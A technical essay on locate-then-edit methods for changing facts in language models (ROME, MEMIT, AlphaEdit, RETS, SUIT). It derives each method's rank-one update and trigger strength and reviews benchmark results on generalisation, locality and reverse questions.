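If a matrix takes Paris to France, its inverse might seem to offer a way from France back to Paris. Hernandez and colleagues did invert their maps, for a different purpose. They wanted to change a subject's vector so that the model would give a new answer o′ in place of o. With β = 1, the change Δs has to satisfy

W(s + Δs) + b = o′

and subtracting Ws + b = o gives

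Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Adding Δs to the vector for Miles Davis, for example, should make the model complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" instead of "trumpet".

The exact inverse works badly because W shrinks some directions almost to nothing, and undoing this greatly magnifies small errors. Hernandez and colleagues therefore used a low-rank pseudoinverse, which inverts only the directions that W transmits strongly. This is enough to change a musician's instrument from trumpet to guitar, but probably not to recover Miles Davis from "trumpet", because many people play the trumpet and a map that sends them all to the same answer is unlikely to preserve what distinguishes them.

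In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) applied the inverse to objects to obtain directions for concepts such as "located in France". In Llama 2 7B, these directions identified the right object for a subject 81% of the time, compared with 73% for a standard linear classifier. But each direction represents what all the subjects with that object have in common, so it can't single out Paris among French cities. The researchers excluded one-to-one relations such as capitals because each object has only one subject, which leaves no second subject for testing. Whether an inverse could recover one particular subject from such a relation remains open.

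Researchers would compute even a perfect inverse outside the model. To answer a reverse question, the model itself would have to compute the inverse and then turn the resulting subject vector into a word. Chughtai and colleagues stress this last step, because recognising a name in the input is a different task from producing it as output. They note that modern models use separate matrices for the two tasks, though this can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both. They offer their account of one-way recall as a partial explanation of the reversal curse and call the evidence for it "indirect and suggestive".

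In "What is the capital of England?", the words "capital of" may raise the scores of many capitals, including Paris, but the vector at "England" raises London's score more. The association from Paris to England can't change the answer, because it starts from "Paris", which isn't in the prompt. When asked for the capital of France, models answer "Paris" by a path that starts from "France". In GPT-2 small, that path runs partly through the weights of head L9H8, which a change to an MLP matrix does not alter.

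## What a locate-then-edit update writes into the weights

ROME changes the output matrix W, which turns keys into values, in a single MLP layer (layer 18 of GPT-2 XL or layer 6 of GPT-J). To make the model output "England" for a prompt about Paris, ROME computes the key for "Paris", k*, searches for a new value, v*, and then changes W so that it maps k* to v*. England has its own key, but ROME doesn't use it and uses the word "England" only as the target output.

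### The key and the value

The key k* is the vector that enters the output matrix at the last subject token. This vector varies a little with the text before the name, because attention adds information from that text. Meng and colleagues therefore let the model generate some random prefixes, put the subject's name after each one, and average the resulting keys:

k* = (1/N) Σ k(xⱼ + s)

Here xⱼ is a prefix, s is the subject, and k(·) is the key at the last token of the text in brackets. The main text describes 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but an appendix describes 20, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Averaging over prefixes slightly raised ROME's overall score on CounterFact, which combines efficacy, generalization and locality, from 86.1 to 89.2. Adding more or longer prefixes made almost no difference.

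Each of these texts ends with the subject, so the relation can't affect k*. Editing which country Paris is the capital of would use the same key as editing which river runs through Paris.

To find v*, Meng and colleagues take the prompt they want to edit, here "Paris is the capital of", and again put prefixes before it. They replace the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector z and adjust z by gradient descent, without changing any weights. The search minimises the sum of two terms:

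L(z) = average of −log P(o* | xⱼ + p) + KL("Paris is a")

The first term, in which p is the prompt, falls as "England" becomes more probable. The second is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the model's predictions after "Paris is a" with and without z, so it penalises vectors that change the model's predictions about what kind of thing Paris is. The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss reaches 0.05. If the second term were zero, a loss of 0.05 would mean a probability of about 95% for "England".

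The penalty doesn't always work. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

This loss rewards the model for producing "England" after a prompt about Paris, but not for producing "Paris" after a prompt about England.

### Fitting the pair into the matrix

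Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer ordinarily receives, and let the columns of V be their values. ROME looks for a new matrix W′ that returns v* for k* exactly and otherwise stays as close as possible to the old values:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k* = v*

Suppose that W was already the best fit to K and V before the edit. Then it satisfies the standard equation for least squares, W·KKᵀ = VKᵀ. Write C for KKᵀ. The constraint brings in a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and the equation for the new matrix becomes

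W′C = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ

Subtracting the old equation from the new one leaves (W′ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ. Since C is symmetric, this gives W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. Substituting into W′k* = v* determines Λ, and the result is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The added matrix is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has rank one, which explains the "rank-one" in the method's name.

Nobody has a list of all the keys a model learned in training, but the formula needs only C. Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 keys, which they collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model and using every token, not just the names. The scale of C cancels out of the formula, so the average of kkᵀ over this sample, the second moment of ordinary keys, works as well as the sum.

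The formula doesn't depend on the assumption that pretraining made W a least-squares fit, which is doubtful because pretraining minimises a different loss. The same update follows from choosing the matrix W′ that satisfies W′k* = v* with the smallest total squared change to the layer's outputs for ordinary keys.

### How much of the edit a query receives

Now suppose that the edited layer receives a key k from some other piece of text. Multiplying it by W′ gives

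W′k = Wk + α(k)·(v* − Wk*)

α(k) = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The vector v* − Wk* is the installed edit, the difference between the new and old values for Paris. The update adds a multiple of this vector at every position in every text. The multiple, α(k), is the trigger strength of the key k at that position. It equals 1 for k*. Because α is linear in k, it also averages exactly 1 over the keys from the prefixed texts that were averaged to produce k*. For other keys it can take any value, including a negative one.

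The formula for α contains only the two keys and C, so the new object and the relation affect what the edit adds but not where.

In a toy example with invented numbers, keys have four components, which stand for "is a place", "Paris", "Marseille" and "England". The table gives α for an edit whose key k* is Paris, with two choices of C.

| Text | Key | α with C = I | α with C = diag(9, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
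| Paris, as in the edit | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Paris, in a paraphrase | (2, 1.8, 0, 0) | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Marseille | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| England | (2, 0, 0, 2) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With C = I, the formula compares dot products. The dot product of k* with itself is 4 + 4 = 8, and with Marseille's key it is 4, so Marseille receives half of the edit only because it is a place. Such an edit would do badly on locality, because it could make the model place Marseille in England as well.

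In the second case, the "place" component is common in ordinary text, and its average square is nine times that of the others. C⁻¹ divides its contribution by nine. The dot product of k* with itself becomes 4/9 + 4, or about 4.44, and with Marseille's key it becomes 4/9, so Marseille's α falls to 0.1. The paraphrase's α falls very little because the paraphrase shares the rarer "Paris" component with k*.

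The formula treats England's key the same way as Marseille's, even though the edit is about England and should leave Marseille alone. The ROME update minimizes the sum of α(k)² over ordinary keys while keeping α(k*) at 1. Wikipedia mentions England very often, so England's key, or one close to it, is probably among the ordinary keys whose α the update makes small. The term that protects locality therefore also keeps the edit from affecting the reverse question.

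A larger α at "England" wouldn't help anyway. If England's key triggered the edit fully (α = 1), the layer would add v* − Wk* at "England". Meng and colleagues optimised v* to make later layers output "England", and subtracting Wk* removes some of what the layer supplied about Paris. If anything, this addition should make "England", not "Paris", a more likely answer to "What is the capital of England?" It would also interfere with every other question about England.

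All of this is deduced from the formula rather than measured. A vector that the search tuned for one position may have unexpected effects at another. Later layers also aren't linear, so α doesn't translate directly into a change in the answer. An α of 0.5 could flip the answer to one prompt and have no visible effect on another. But neither complication is a reason to expect "Paris".

The ROME paper mentions direction only briefly, in its limitations, where it says that the Space Needle sentence and its reverse take two edits. Meng and colleagues explain this by saying that the model stores the two separately. They report no experiment on this, and none of their scores involves giving the model the new object and asking for the subject. The formula supports only the narrower claim that the edit works in one direction, however the model stores its facts. The second edit would have Seattle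 as its subject. In the Paris example, the subject would be England, with a key taken at "England" and a value optimised to produce "Paris".

### MEMIT

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and applying it repeatedly damages the model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads them over several layers.

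Its formula for a single layer drops the demand that each new key return its new value exactly. Instead it minimises the squared errors on old and new pairs together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats this as the main difference between the two methods' objectives, which otherwise have the same aim of preserving old pairs and memorising new ones. If K₁ holds the keys of the new facts and R holds the difference between each new value and the old one, the change to the matrix is

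Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the second moment of ordinary keys multiplied by λ, typically 15,000. The scale of C cancels in ROME, but here a larger λ gives the old pairs more weight and weakens the edit.

For a single fact, this formula reduces to ROME's with a smaller step. Let q = (C₀⁻¹k*)ᵀk*. A query with key k then receives

α(k) · q / (1 + q)

times the edit, where α is the same function as before. In the toy case with C₀ = diag(9, 1, 1, 1), q is about 4.44. Paris receives 82% of the edit, the paraphrase 74%, and Marseille and England 8% each. The edit is weaker everywhere, but the ratios between keys don't change.

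MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers. It first computes a vector z that could replace the whole residual-stream vector at the last subject token in the highest edited layer, using a search much like ROME's search for v*. In GPT-J, the edited layers are 3 to 8, so z belongs to layer 8. MEMIT then updates the layers from lowest to highest. Layer 3 supplies one sixth of the gap between the current vector and z, layer 4 supplies one fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest, so each layer contributes about a sixth of the total. MEMIT recomputes the model's vectors after each step because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

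Meng and colleagues tested this with 10,000 true facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, on GPT-J:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

By the end, ROME had destroyed almost all of the model's ability to answer the unrelated questions. MEMIT had cost it very little.

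For each layer, MEMIT computes keys as ROME does, from texts that consist of a prefix followed by the subject. With thousands of edits, a query receives a mixture of thousands of installed vectors, whose strengths come from comparing the query with the keys of the edited subjects. If a batch includes Paris but not England as a subject, it has no key computed at "England" for a query to match.

### AlphaEdit

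MEMIT inserts a large batch of edits well, but when users edit the same model repeatedly, small disturbances to old knowledge add up. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by forbidding changes in the directions that old keys use, whereas MEMIT only penalises them.

The method collects keys K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia fact triples and looks for directions that are absent from all of them. The matrix P projects a vector onto those directions. If the change to the weights has the form ΔP, then ΔPK₀ = 0, and the layer returns exactly the old value for every key in K₀. In practice almost no direction is completely absent, so the method treats a direction as absent if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is at most 0.01. The edited layer therefore preserves the old values very closely but not exactly.

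For a first edit of a single fact, Fang and colleagues' solution simplifies to

(Pk*)ᵀk / (1 + (Pk*)ᵀk*)

times the edit for a query with key k. This is the same structure again, with P in place of C⁻¹. ROME reduces the influence of common directions, and AlphaEdit removes it. If old keys in the toy case used only the "place" component, P would delete that component and keep the other three. Paris would then receive 80% of the edit, the paraphrase 72%, and Marseille and England nothing.

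AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT is large when edits accumulate. After 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on efficacy, 94.2% on paraphrases and 67.9% on neighbouring subjects, while MEMIT scored 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6%. AlphaEdit still reduced accuracy on neighbouring subjects, where the unedited model scored 89.5%.

AlphaEdit's keys probably don't depend on the relation any more than ROME's do, even though Fang and colleagues describe the key as encoding the subject and the relation together. They present their method as MEMIT with one added line of code for the projection, so it should take its keys from the same prefixed subject names. England is likely a subject in at least one of the 100,000 triples, and if so, AlphaEdit explicitly keeps the layer's response to that key at its old value. This protection makes the edited model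 less likely to answer the reverse question correctly by accident.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME and MEMIT use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. Causal tracing restores parts of a corrupted run to find the vectors that carry a fact. An edit seems likely to work best where the fact is, and Meng and colleagues found support for this by applying ROME at many layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. On average, edits generalised best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, close to where tracing found the strongest effects.

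Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this agreement holds for individual facts. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers, restoring five at a time, and recorded what fraction of the lost probability came back at each layer. For many facts, this fraction peaked outside the range that editing methods use. Some facts appeared to be stored at layers 1 to 3, and others at layers 16 to 20.

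The team then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and measured the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing locates the fact and editing works best there, the tracing and editing measurements should be positively correlated. Their correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

A regression that pools all the layers supports the same conclusion. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added about 0.1 percentage points.

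I would read the 94.7% with some care. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was very little variation to explain among the layers where it works. The large figure probably comes mostly from the contrast with the last layer. Even so, tracing isn't needed to choose which layer to edit, because ROME succeeds at nearly every tested layer, including layers where tracing found nothing.

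Hase and colleagues also tried to make the two tasks more alike. They erased facts instead of replacing them, strengthened facts the model already knew, and trained the model to output the true answer when the subject's embeddings were noisy, as they are in tracing. They repeated this with MEMIT and with fine-tuning of one layer or five. Tracing helped most to predict edit success in the noisy-subject task, but even there it added only about 3 percentage points to the variance explained by the choice of layer. The results also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE and for other measures of edit success.

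Their explanation is that layers add to a shared running total, so an edit in one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. They summarise it as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to a conjecture in the ROME paper, where Meng and colleagues suggested that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, an edit to any middle layer should work, and a fact's tracing peak should be little help in choosing the layer. But the conjecture doesn't cover successful edits outside the middle layers, and it weakens the case for using tracing to pick one layer.

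Later work mostly supports the objection. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up studies confirmed it on more models, and proposes choosing layers by their gradients instead. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing gives different layers for different wordings of the same fact. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the peak was at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the sentence.

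*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results for models that fill in masked words using the text on both sides. In LLaDA, the layers where tracing showed strong effects were also the layers where edits worked, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked in layers well beyond those that tracing picked out. The 0.98 correlation compares layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared facts, so the two results don't contradict each other.

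Tracing is still used to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) uses it for MEMIT in six model configurations. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses it to pick layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, but also tests eight candidate ranges directly, with 1,000 edits each. The direct test is better evidence, and researchers who can run it hardly need tracing.

### Two replies

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't hold the fact. Their argument is about patching, which means copying part of a vector from one model run into another.

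A vector inside an MLP might have two components. The first differs between two prompts but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but normally does nothing because it is the same for both prompts. For example, the vector might be (1, 0) for prompt A and (−1, 0) for prompt B. Copying only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from A to B changes B's vector to (0, 1). The prompts differ along this direction because of the first component, but moving along it also changes the second. The second component is now active and changes the answer, although the model never used it for this purpose.

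Makelov and colleagues show that such a patch corresponds approximately to a rank-one edit of the weights. An edit can therefore create a new path from subject to object without changing the one the model was using. ROME's formula fits this account well, since it requires a key that distinguishes Paris from other text and a value that later layers respond to, and it works the same way whether or not Wk* contained anything about France.

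In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) dispute the wider conclusion that knowing how a model recalls facts doesn't help with editing them. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. In their tests, editing the parts it selected was often no better than training the whole model, and sometimes worse. They say this is because tracing measures only the effect on the output, so it tends to favour the later parts of the model that extract an attribute. They think edits should instead change the earlier MLPs that look it up.

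They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For the athletes and sports from Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding*, they trained a linear classifier on each layer's vectors to predict the sport, then selected the MLP layers where its accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, whose answers are too varied for a classifier, they looked for MLPs that affected the answer through the extraction components. They then fine-tuned only the selected parts to give 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport. They kept the number of trainable weights the same for the lookup layers, the parts that tracing selected and a random selection.

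The difference showed up when the team switched to multiple-choice questions. Models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport more than 40% more often than models edited in any other way. The other edits barely carried over to this format.

The team also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at the locations tracing had identified recovered up to 63% of the answers they had supposedly lost, compared with about 20% for models with edited lookup layers. This is probably because the tracing-based edits left the old sport in the early layers, where classifiers could still detect it almost perfectly.

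This is good evidence that a detailed account of recall can improve an edit. However, when the task was to change every athlete in a sport to golf, the choice of which parts to edit made little difference. On CounterFact, the retraining test didn't distinguish the methods, because none of the edited models relearned the facts. The main limit is that Guo and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on many weights, so their results don't show that a rank-one update would benefit in the same way. They also didn't test reverse questions. A multiple-choice question about an athlete contains the athlete's name, and an edit that changes how the model looks up the athlete's sport still takes effect at that name.

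### What the dispute leaves standing

The formula for α still holds, because its derivation doesn't depend on the reason for choosing the layer. Whether the edit is at layer 3 or layer 20, k* is the key at the last subject token, and a query receives the edit in proportion to how well its key matches k*.

The evidence for the choice of token is stronger than the evidence for the choice of layer. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of MLPs at the last subject token, and that ROME works better there than at other tokens. They add in a footnote that this rests on averages and that a test on individual facts would be stronger. This caveat is fair, because averages misled people about layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds the strongest tracing effects at this token in newer models (Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B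 and LLaMA-3-8B), though for general rules such as formulas, not for facts about single entities.

A locate-then-edit update adds a signal that competes with the model's old associations, rather than finding the model's record of a fact and overwriting it. When an edit succeeds in layers where tracing finds no sign of the fact, it must be outweighing old associations that remain in other layers, as well as those in the attention heads. The edit adds no signal to compete with the weights that lead from "England" to "London".

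## Which questions about the subject the edit reaches

An edit takes effect wherever the edited layer receives a key close enough to the one computed for "Paris". Questions about Paris differ in whether they produce such a key. Some name Paris in a slightly different sentence, some ask about its river or mayor, and some lead to Paris without naming it.

### New wording, longer texts and other names

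In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how far a subject's key moves when the surrounding text or the name itself changes. They compared keys in layer 5 of LLaMA-2 for 100 facts from CounterFact. Their measure, kᵀC⁻¹k* scaled so that the original key scores 1, is in effect the trigger strength α(k).

Adding 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text left scores between 0.2 and 0.9. Using a different name for the subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", generally lowered the score below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Both names end in "Slovenia", but in the longer one, attention has already mixed in "Republic of" by that word. Shuffling the tokens of a name had a similar effect.

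The team then edited 400 other facts, one at a time, and counted an edit as successful only if the model ranked the new object first. R-ROME and EMMET are later methods from the same family as ROME and MEMIT.

| Method | Original prompt | Paraphrase | Long unrelated text added | Subject renamed | Subject's tokens shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0% | 63.8% | 89.8% | 62.6% | 13.7% |
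| MEMIT | 99.3% | 71.9% | 94.3% | 73.4% | 32.0% |
| R-ROME | 99.7% | 62.1% | 90.7% | 61.7% | 16.1% |
| EMMET | 99.7% | 63.0% | 83.0% | 60.9% | 16.5% |

ROME scored 63.8% on paraphrases, far below the 96.4% that Meng and colleagues reported for GPT-2 XL, but they tested a different model and used a more lenient scoring rule. The last column matters least because, as the team accepts, "ia Sloven" no longer names Slovenia, so an edited model's failure to recognise it is hardly a fault.

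The edit works better on renamed subjects than one would expect from their keys. A trigger strength of 0.4 can be enough if the installed vector is long, and Yan and colleagues found that the new values were much longer than the ones they replaced. But a longer vector also has more effect on unrelated keys that happen to match a little.

The team searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for such accidental matches. The closest unrelated match for Michael Jordan was a passage ending in "Kobe", and for the BMW Z3, one ending in "The Toyota Celica". An edit to Jordan could therefore change what the model produces about Kobe Bryant. These were the closest matches in a very large sample, so they show that close matches exist, but not that they are common.

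The team's remedy, REP, adds a small trained module to the edited layer. It pulls keys for other forms of the subject's name towards k*, and a gate leaves all other keys unchanged. With ROME, success on renamed subjects rose from 61.0% to 88.0% for names in the module's training data, but only from 62.6% to 75.5% for new ones. The largest gain in the paper, from 16.7% to 95.2% with EMMET on Mistral-7B, is for shuffled names that were also in the training data. REP seems to learn a list of names more than a general way to recognize which names refer to Slovenia. It usually reduced locality only slightly, though with EMMET on Qwen2-7B locality fell from 92.5% to 76.4%.

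Turning a statement into a question moves the key much less than naming a different subject does. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) compared keys from statements, questions and instructions about the same fact in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The average cosine similarities between these keys were 0.88 to 0.92, compared with about 0.04 for different subjects. These cosines were computed without C⁻¹. An edit that uses it can still respond quite differently to two such keys, because C⁻¹ magnifies differences in directions that ordinary text seldom uses.

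### Other facts about the same subject

A question about which river runs through Paris produces nearly the same key as a question about which country Paris is in, so the edited layer adds the same vector in both cases. The later layers determine whether "England" then wrongly appears in the answer about the river.

Editing one fact about a subject often changes the model's answers to other questions about that subject. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit that changed the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship from German to British. The edited model also gave British answers about his other relationships, including his wife. To measure this effect, the team added other facts about each edited subject to CounterFact and checked whether the correct answer to each was still more probable than the object of the edit. They chose facts that the unedited model answered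 correctly, so it scored 100%.

After ROME edits, the score was 41.1% in GPT-2 XL, 48.5% in GPT-J and 53.6% in Llama-2. In GPT-2 XL, the new object was thus more probable than the correct answer on more than half of the questions about other facts. The test may understate the damage. If an edit with the new object "Britain" also changes Reus's club from Borussia Dortmund to Manchester United, it still passes as long as "Dortmund" is more probable than "Britain".

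Such leaks are likely because of how models extract attributes. Chughtai and colleagues found attention heads that copy a subject's attributes to the end of the prompt whether or not they are relevant to it. If an edit makes "Britain" a very strong attribute of Reus, those heads can copy it into every answer about him.

*Relation Also Knows* proposes to edit elsewhere. Its method, RETS, takes the key from the last token of the relation, such as "of" in "Marco Reus is a citizen of". By this point, attention can have brought in both the name and the relation. RETS also edits a later layer, 36 instead of 18 in GPT-2 XL, because attributes related to the relation accumulate at this token until about that layer. A further constraint, computed from prompts about different subjects, limits the edit's effect on them. For GPT-2 XL, the results were:

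| Method | Paraphrases | Other subjects, same relation | Same subject, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 24.1% | 78.6% | 100.0% |
| ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| RETS without the constraint | 67.2% | 35.1% | 86.9% |
| RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |

Without the constraint, the edit mostly stopped changing the model's answers about other facts concerning Reus, but it began changing answers about other people's citizenship. We would expect this if an edit affects other questions about whatever its key mainly represents. The constraint prevented most of the new errors, but RETS still generalised much worse to paraphrases than ROME did. RETS also made generated text more repetitive, with a fluency score of 577 compared with ROME's 623.

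### Several edits to one subject

Suppose an editor wants to change both the country and the river of Paris. Both edits use the same key, k*, but they need different values, v₁ and v₂, and a matrix can return only one vector for k*.

If MEMIT receives both edits in one batch, it minimises

‖Wk* − v₁‖² + ‖Wk* − v₂‖² = 2‖Wk* − (v₁ + v₂)/2‖² + a constant

together with its usual penalty for changing old pairs. The best compromise lies between the old value and the average of v₁ and v₂, so each edit arrives at no more than half strength. If the edits arrive one after the other, the later one moves the output to v₂. The earlier edit survives only to the extent that v₂ happens to preserve it.

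CounterFact contains few such cases because it averages 1.1 facts per subject. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, therefore built S2RKE, a benchmark of 22,064 facts about 4,503 subjects, with at least three facts per subject. They tested six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2, and repeated each test 30 times. ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject than when each concerned a different one. The performance of the other three methods dropped only slightly, but it had less room to drop because they were worse at editing to begin with.

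To check whether later edits were responsible, the team then compared sequences whose first and last edits shared a subject with sequences whose first and last edits didn't. The first edit scored much lower when the two shared a subject. With MEMIT on GPT-J, the keys for two edits to one subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, as assumed in the averaging argument.

MEMIT-Merge, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids the conflict by grouping edits by subject. It searches for a single value that produces every new answer when the prompt supplies the matching relation:

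v* = the vector v that minimises Σⱼ −log P(oⱼ* | s, rⱼ)

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* compares MEMIT-Merge with other methods on S2RKE, using questions phrased as instructions to a chat model. It also introduces a method of its own, RoSE. The efficacy scores were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 26.0% | 22.4% |
| MEMIT | 50.5% | 35.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8% | 34.3% |
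| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| RoSE | 86.7% | 87.3% |

However, a merged value is fragile. The paper defines a tolerance radius, R, as the size of the largest random disturbance that can be added to v* while the model still gives the new answer, say, 90% of the time. R averaged 92.9 for single edits to Qwen but only 23.3 for merged edits. This is probably because facts about one subject pull the value in unrelated directions, and few vectors meet several unrelated requirements at once. The update gradients for two relations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.08.

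The paper compares R with the activation deviation, D, which measures how much the edit's contribution changes when the wording does:

D = ‖ΔW(k̃ − k*)‖

ΔW is the change to the weights, and k̃ is the key from a question or an instruction. D averaged 26.1, slightly above the limit for merged edits and far below the limit for single edits. When the researchers replaced C with the identity matrix, D fell to 17.4.

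*Beyond the Covariance Trap* calls the failure a deterministic result of D exceeding R. This is too strong, because the two numbers measure different kinds of movement. If an edit installs a single vector, the change in its contribution always lies along that vector:

ΔW(k̃ − k*) = (α(k̃) − α(k*)) · (installed vector)

A weaker trigger therefore moves the output straight back towards the old value, while random noise mostly moves it in harmless directions. R probably overstates how much of this movement an edit can withstand, so single edits may be less safe than 92.9 suggests.

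RoSE uses the identity matrix in place of C and searches for the value over several wordings of each fact. Each change helped when the team tested it alone, and the two together helped most. Some of the gain may come from including questions and instructions in the search, although the test used different questions and instructions. RoSE needs all the edits to a subject at once, so it doesn't suit a model that receives new facts one at a time.

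On a harder test, which used facts from long conversations, Qwen with RoSE scored only 21.9 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer. The unedited model scored 11.3, and MEMIT-Merge scored 15.9.

### Questions that never name the subject

The question "The city where the Eiffel Tower stands is the capital of which country?" depends on the edited fact but doesn't mention Paris. The model has to find the city before it can find the country. Researchers call this a multi-hop question, and Paris is its implicit subject.

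Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, found that models tend to retrieve facts about an implicit subject from deeper MLP layers than facts about a subject named in the prompt. This makes sense because the model can't represent Paris until it has retrieved the tower's location. By then, the computation may have passed the edited layers, and the deeper layers still associate Paris with France. Nief and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since their fine-tuned models could also retrieve a new fact late, at the last position of the prompt.

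The order of the steps should therefore matter. The question "What language do people speak in the country whose capital is Paris?" mentions Paris, so the edit can take effect in the early layers and lead the model to England. The remaining step, from England to English, uses a fact the edit didn't change.

The team's remedy, IFMET, edits both shallow and deep layers. It adds multi-hop prompts to the usual single-step prompt to find and change the fact at the later stage. Zhang and colleagues report that this significantly improves accuracy on multi-hop questions. The result supports their diagnosis, but part of the improvement could come from using prompts of the same type as the test questions. IFMET also has to write the same fact again at another depth, so it doesn't create a single record that every question can use.

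### Logical consequences

An edit should also change some facts about other subjects. If an edit makes Paris the capital of England, then London presumably no longer is. RippleEdits, a 2024 benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, tests whether an edit carries over to associated facts across several kinds of logical relation.

Qin and colleagues found in 2024 that an edit spreads further to a related fact when the two facts have similar gradients. A fact's gradient is the direction in which the weights would have to move to change its probability fastest. For one output matrix W and one position in the text, we can work out what this similarity consists of. The layer computes v = Wk, so if g is the gradient of a fact's loss with respect to v, its gradient with respect to W is gkᵀ. For two facts, the inner product of these gradients is

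⟨g₁k₁ᵀ, g₂k₂ᵀ⟩ = (g₁·g₂)(k₁·k₂)

A small training step on one fact changes the loss on the other in proportion to this product. For the step to help with the other fact, the two must have similar keys and require similar changes to the layer's output.

"Paris is the capital of" and "London is the capital of" have different subjects, so k₁·k₂ should be small. An edit to the first therefore has little effect on the second, although the two facts are logically connected. The formula depends only on how the model represents the facts, so the edit can just as easily change a fact that ought to stay the same.

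The formula explains leaks into other facts about Marco Reus less well. The keys for these facts match closely, but if the gradients for different relations are nearly perpendicular, as *Beyond the Covariance Trap* found in Qwen, the product is still small. A small training step on his citizenship should then barely affect the answer about his wife. But ROME installs a long vector in one step, and the formula is of little use for predicting the effects of such a large change.

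### Restricting the key and the value

In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) try to remove everything irrelevant from both the key and the value. The key for "Chrome", for example, contains features specific to Chrome and features that many names share, such as being a proper noun. An edit that responds to the shared features will affect other names.

To find these features, they collected keys for 10,000 entities and used singular value decomposition to rank the directions in which the keys are largest. In LLaMA-3, they treated the top directions, which account for 40% of the keys' total squared length, as shared. If the columns of U are these directions, the new key is

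k′ = k − UUᵀk

For the value, other methods search for an unrestricted vector to add to the residual stream h. SUIT searches for only two directions of length 1. Moving along w₁ should favour the new answer, and moving along w₂ should favour the old one. It then adds

δ′ = (h·w₂ − h·w₁)w₁ + (h·w₁ − h·w₂)w₂

If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, this swaps the amounts of h along the two directions. When an edit makes Apple the developer of Chrome, for example, the model then represents "Apple" about as strongly as it used to represent "Google".

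The researchers made 1,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct in batches of 100. Efficacy and paraphrase scores measure how often the model gave the new answer. The last column covers facts about other subjects that the model answered correctly before the edits.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 88.7% | 31.0% |
| Restricted value only | 99.7% | 83.8% | 44.6% |
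| Restricted key only | 96.4% | 77.9% | 74.7% |
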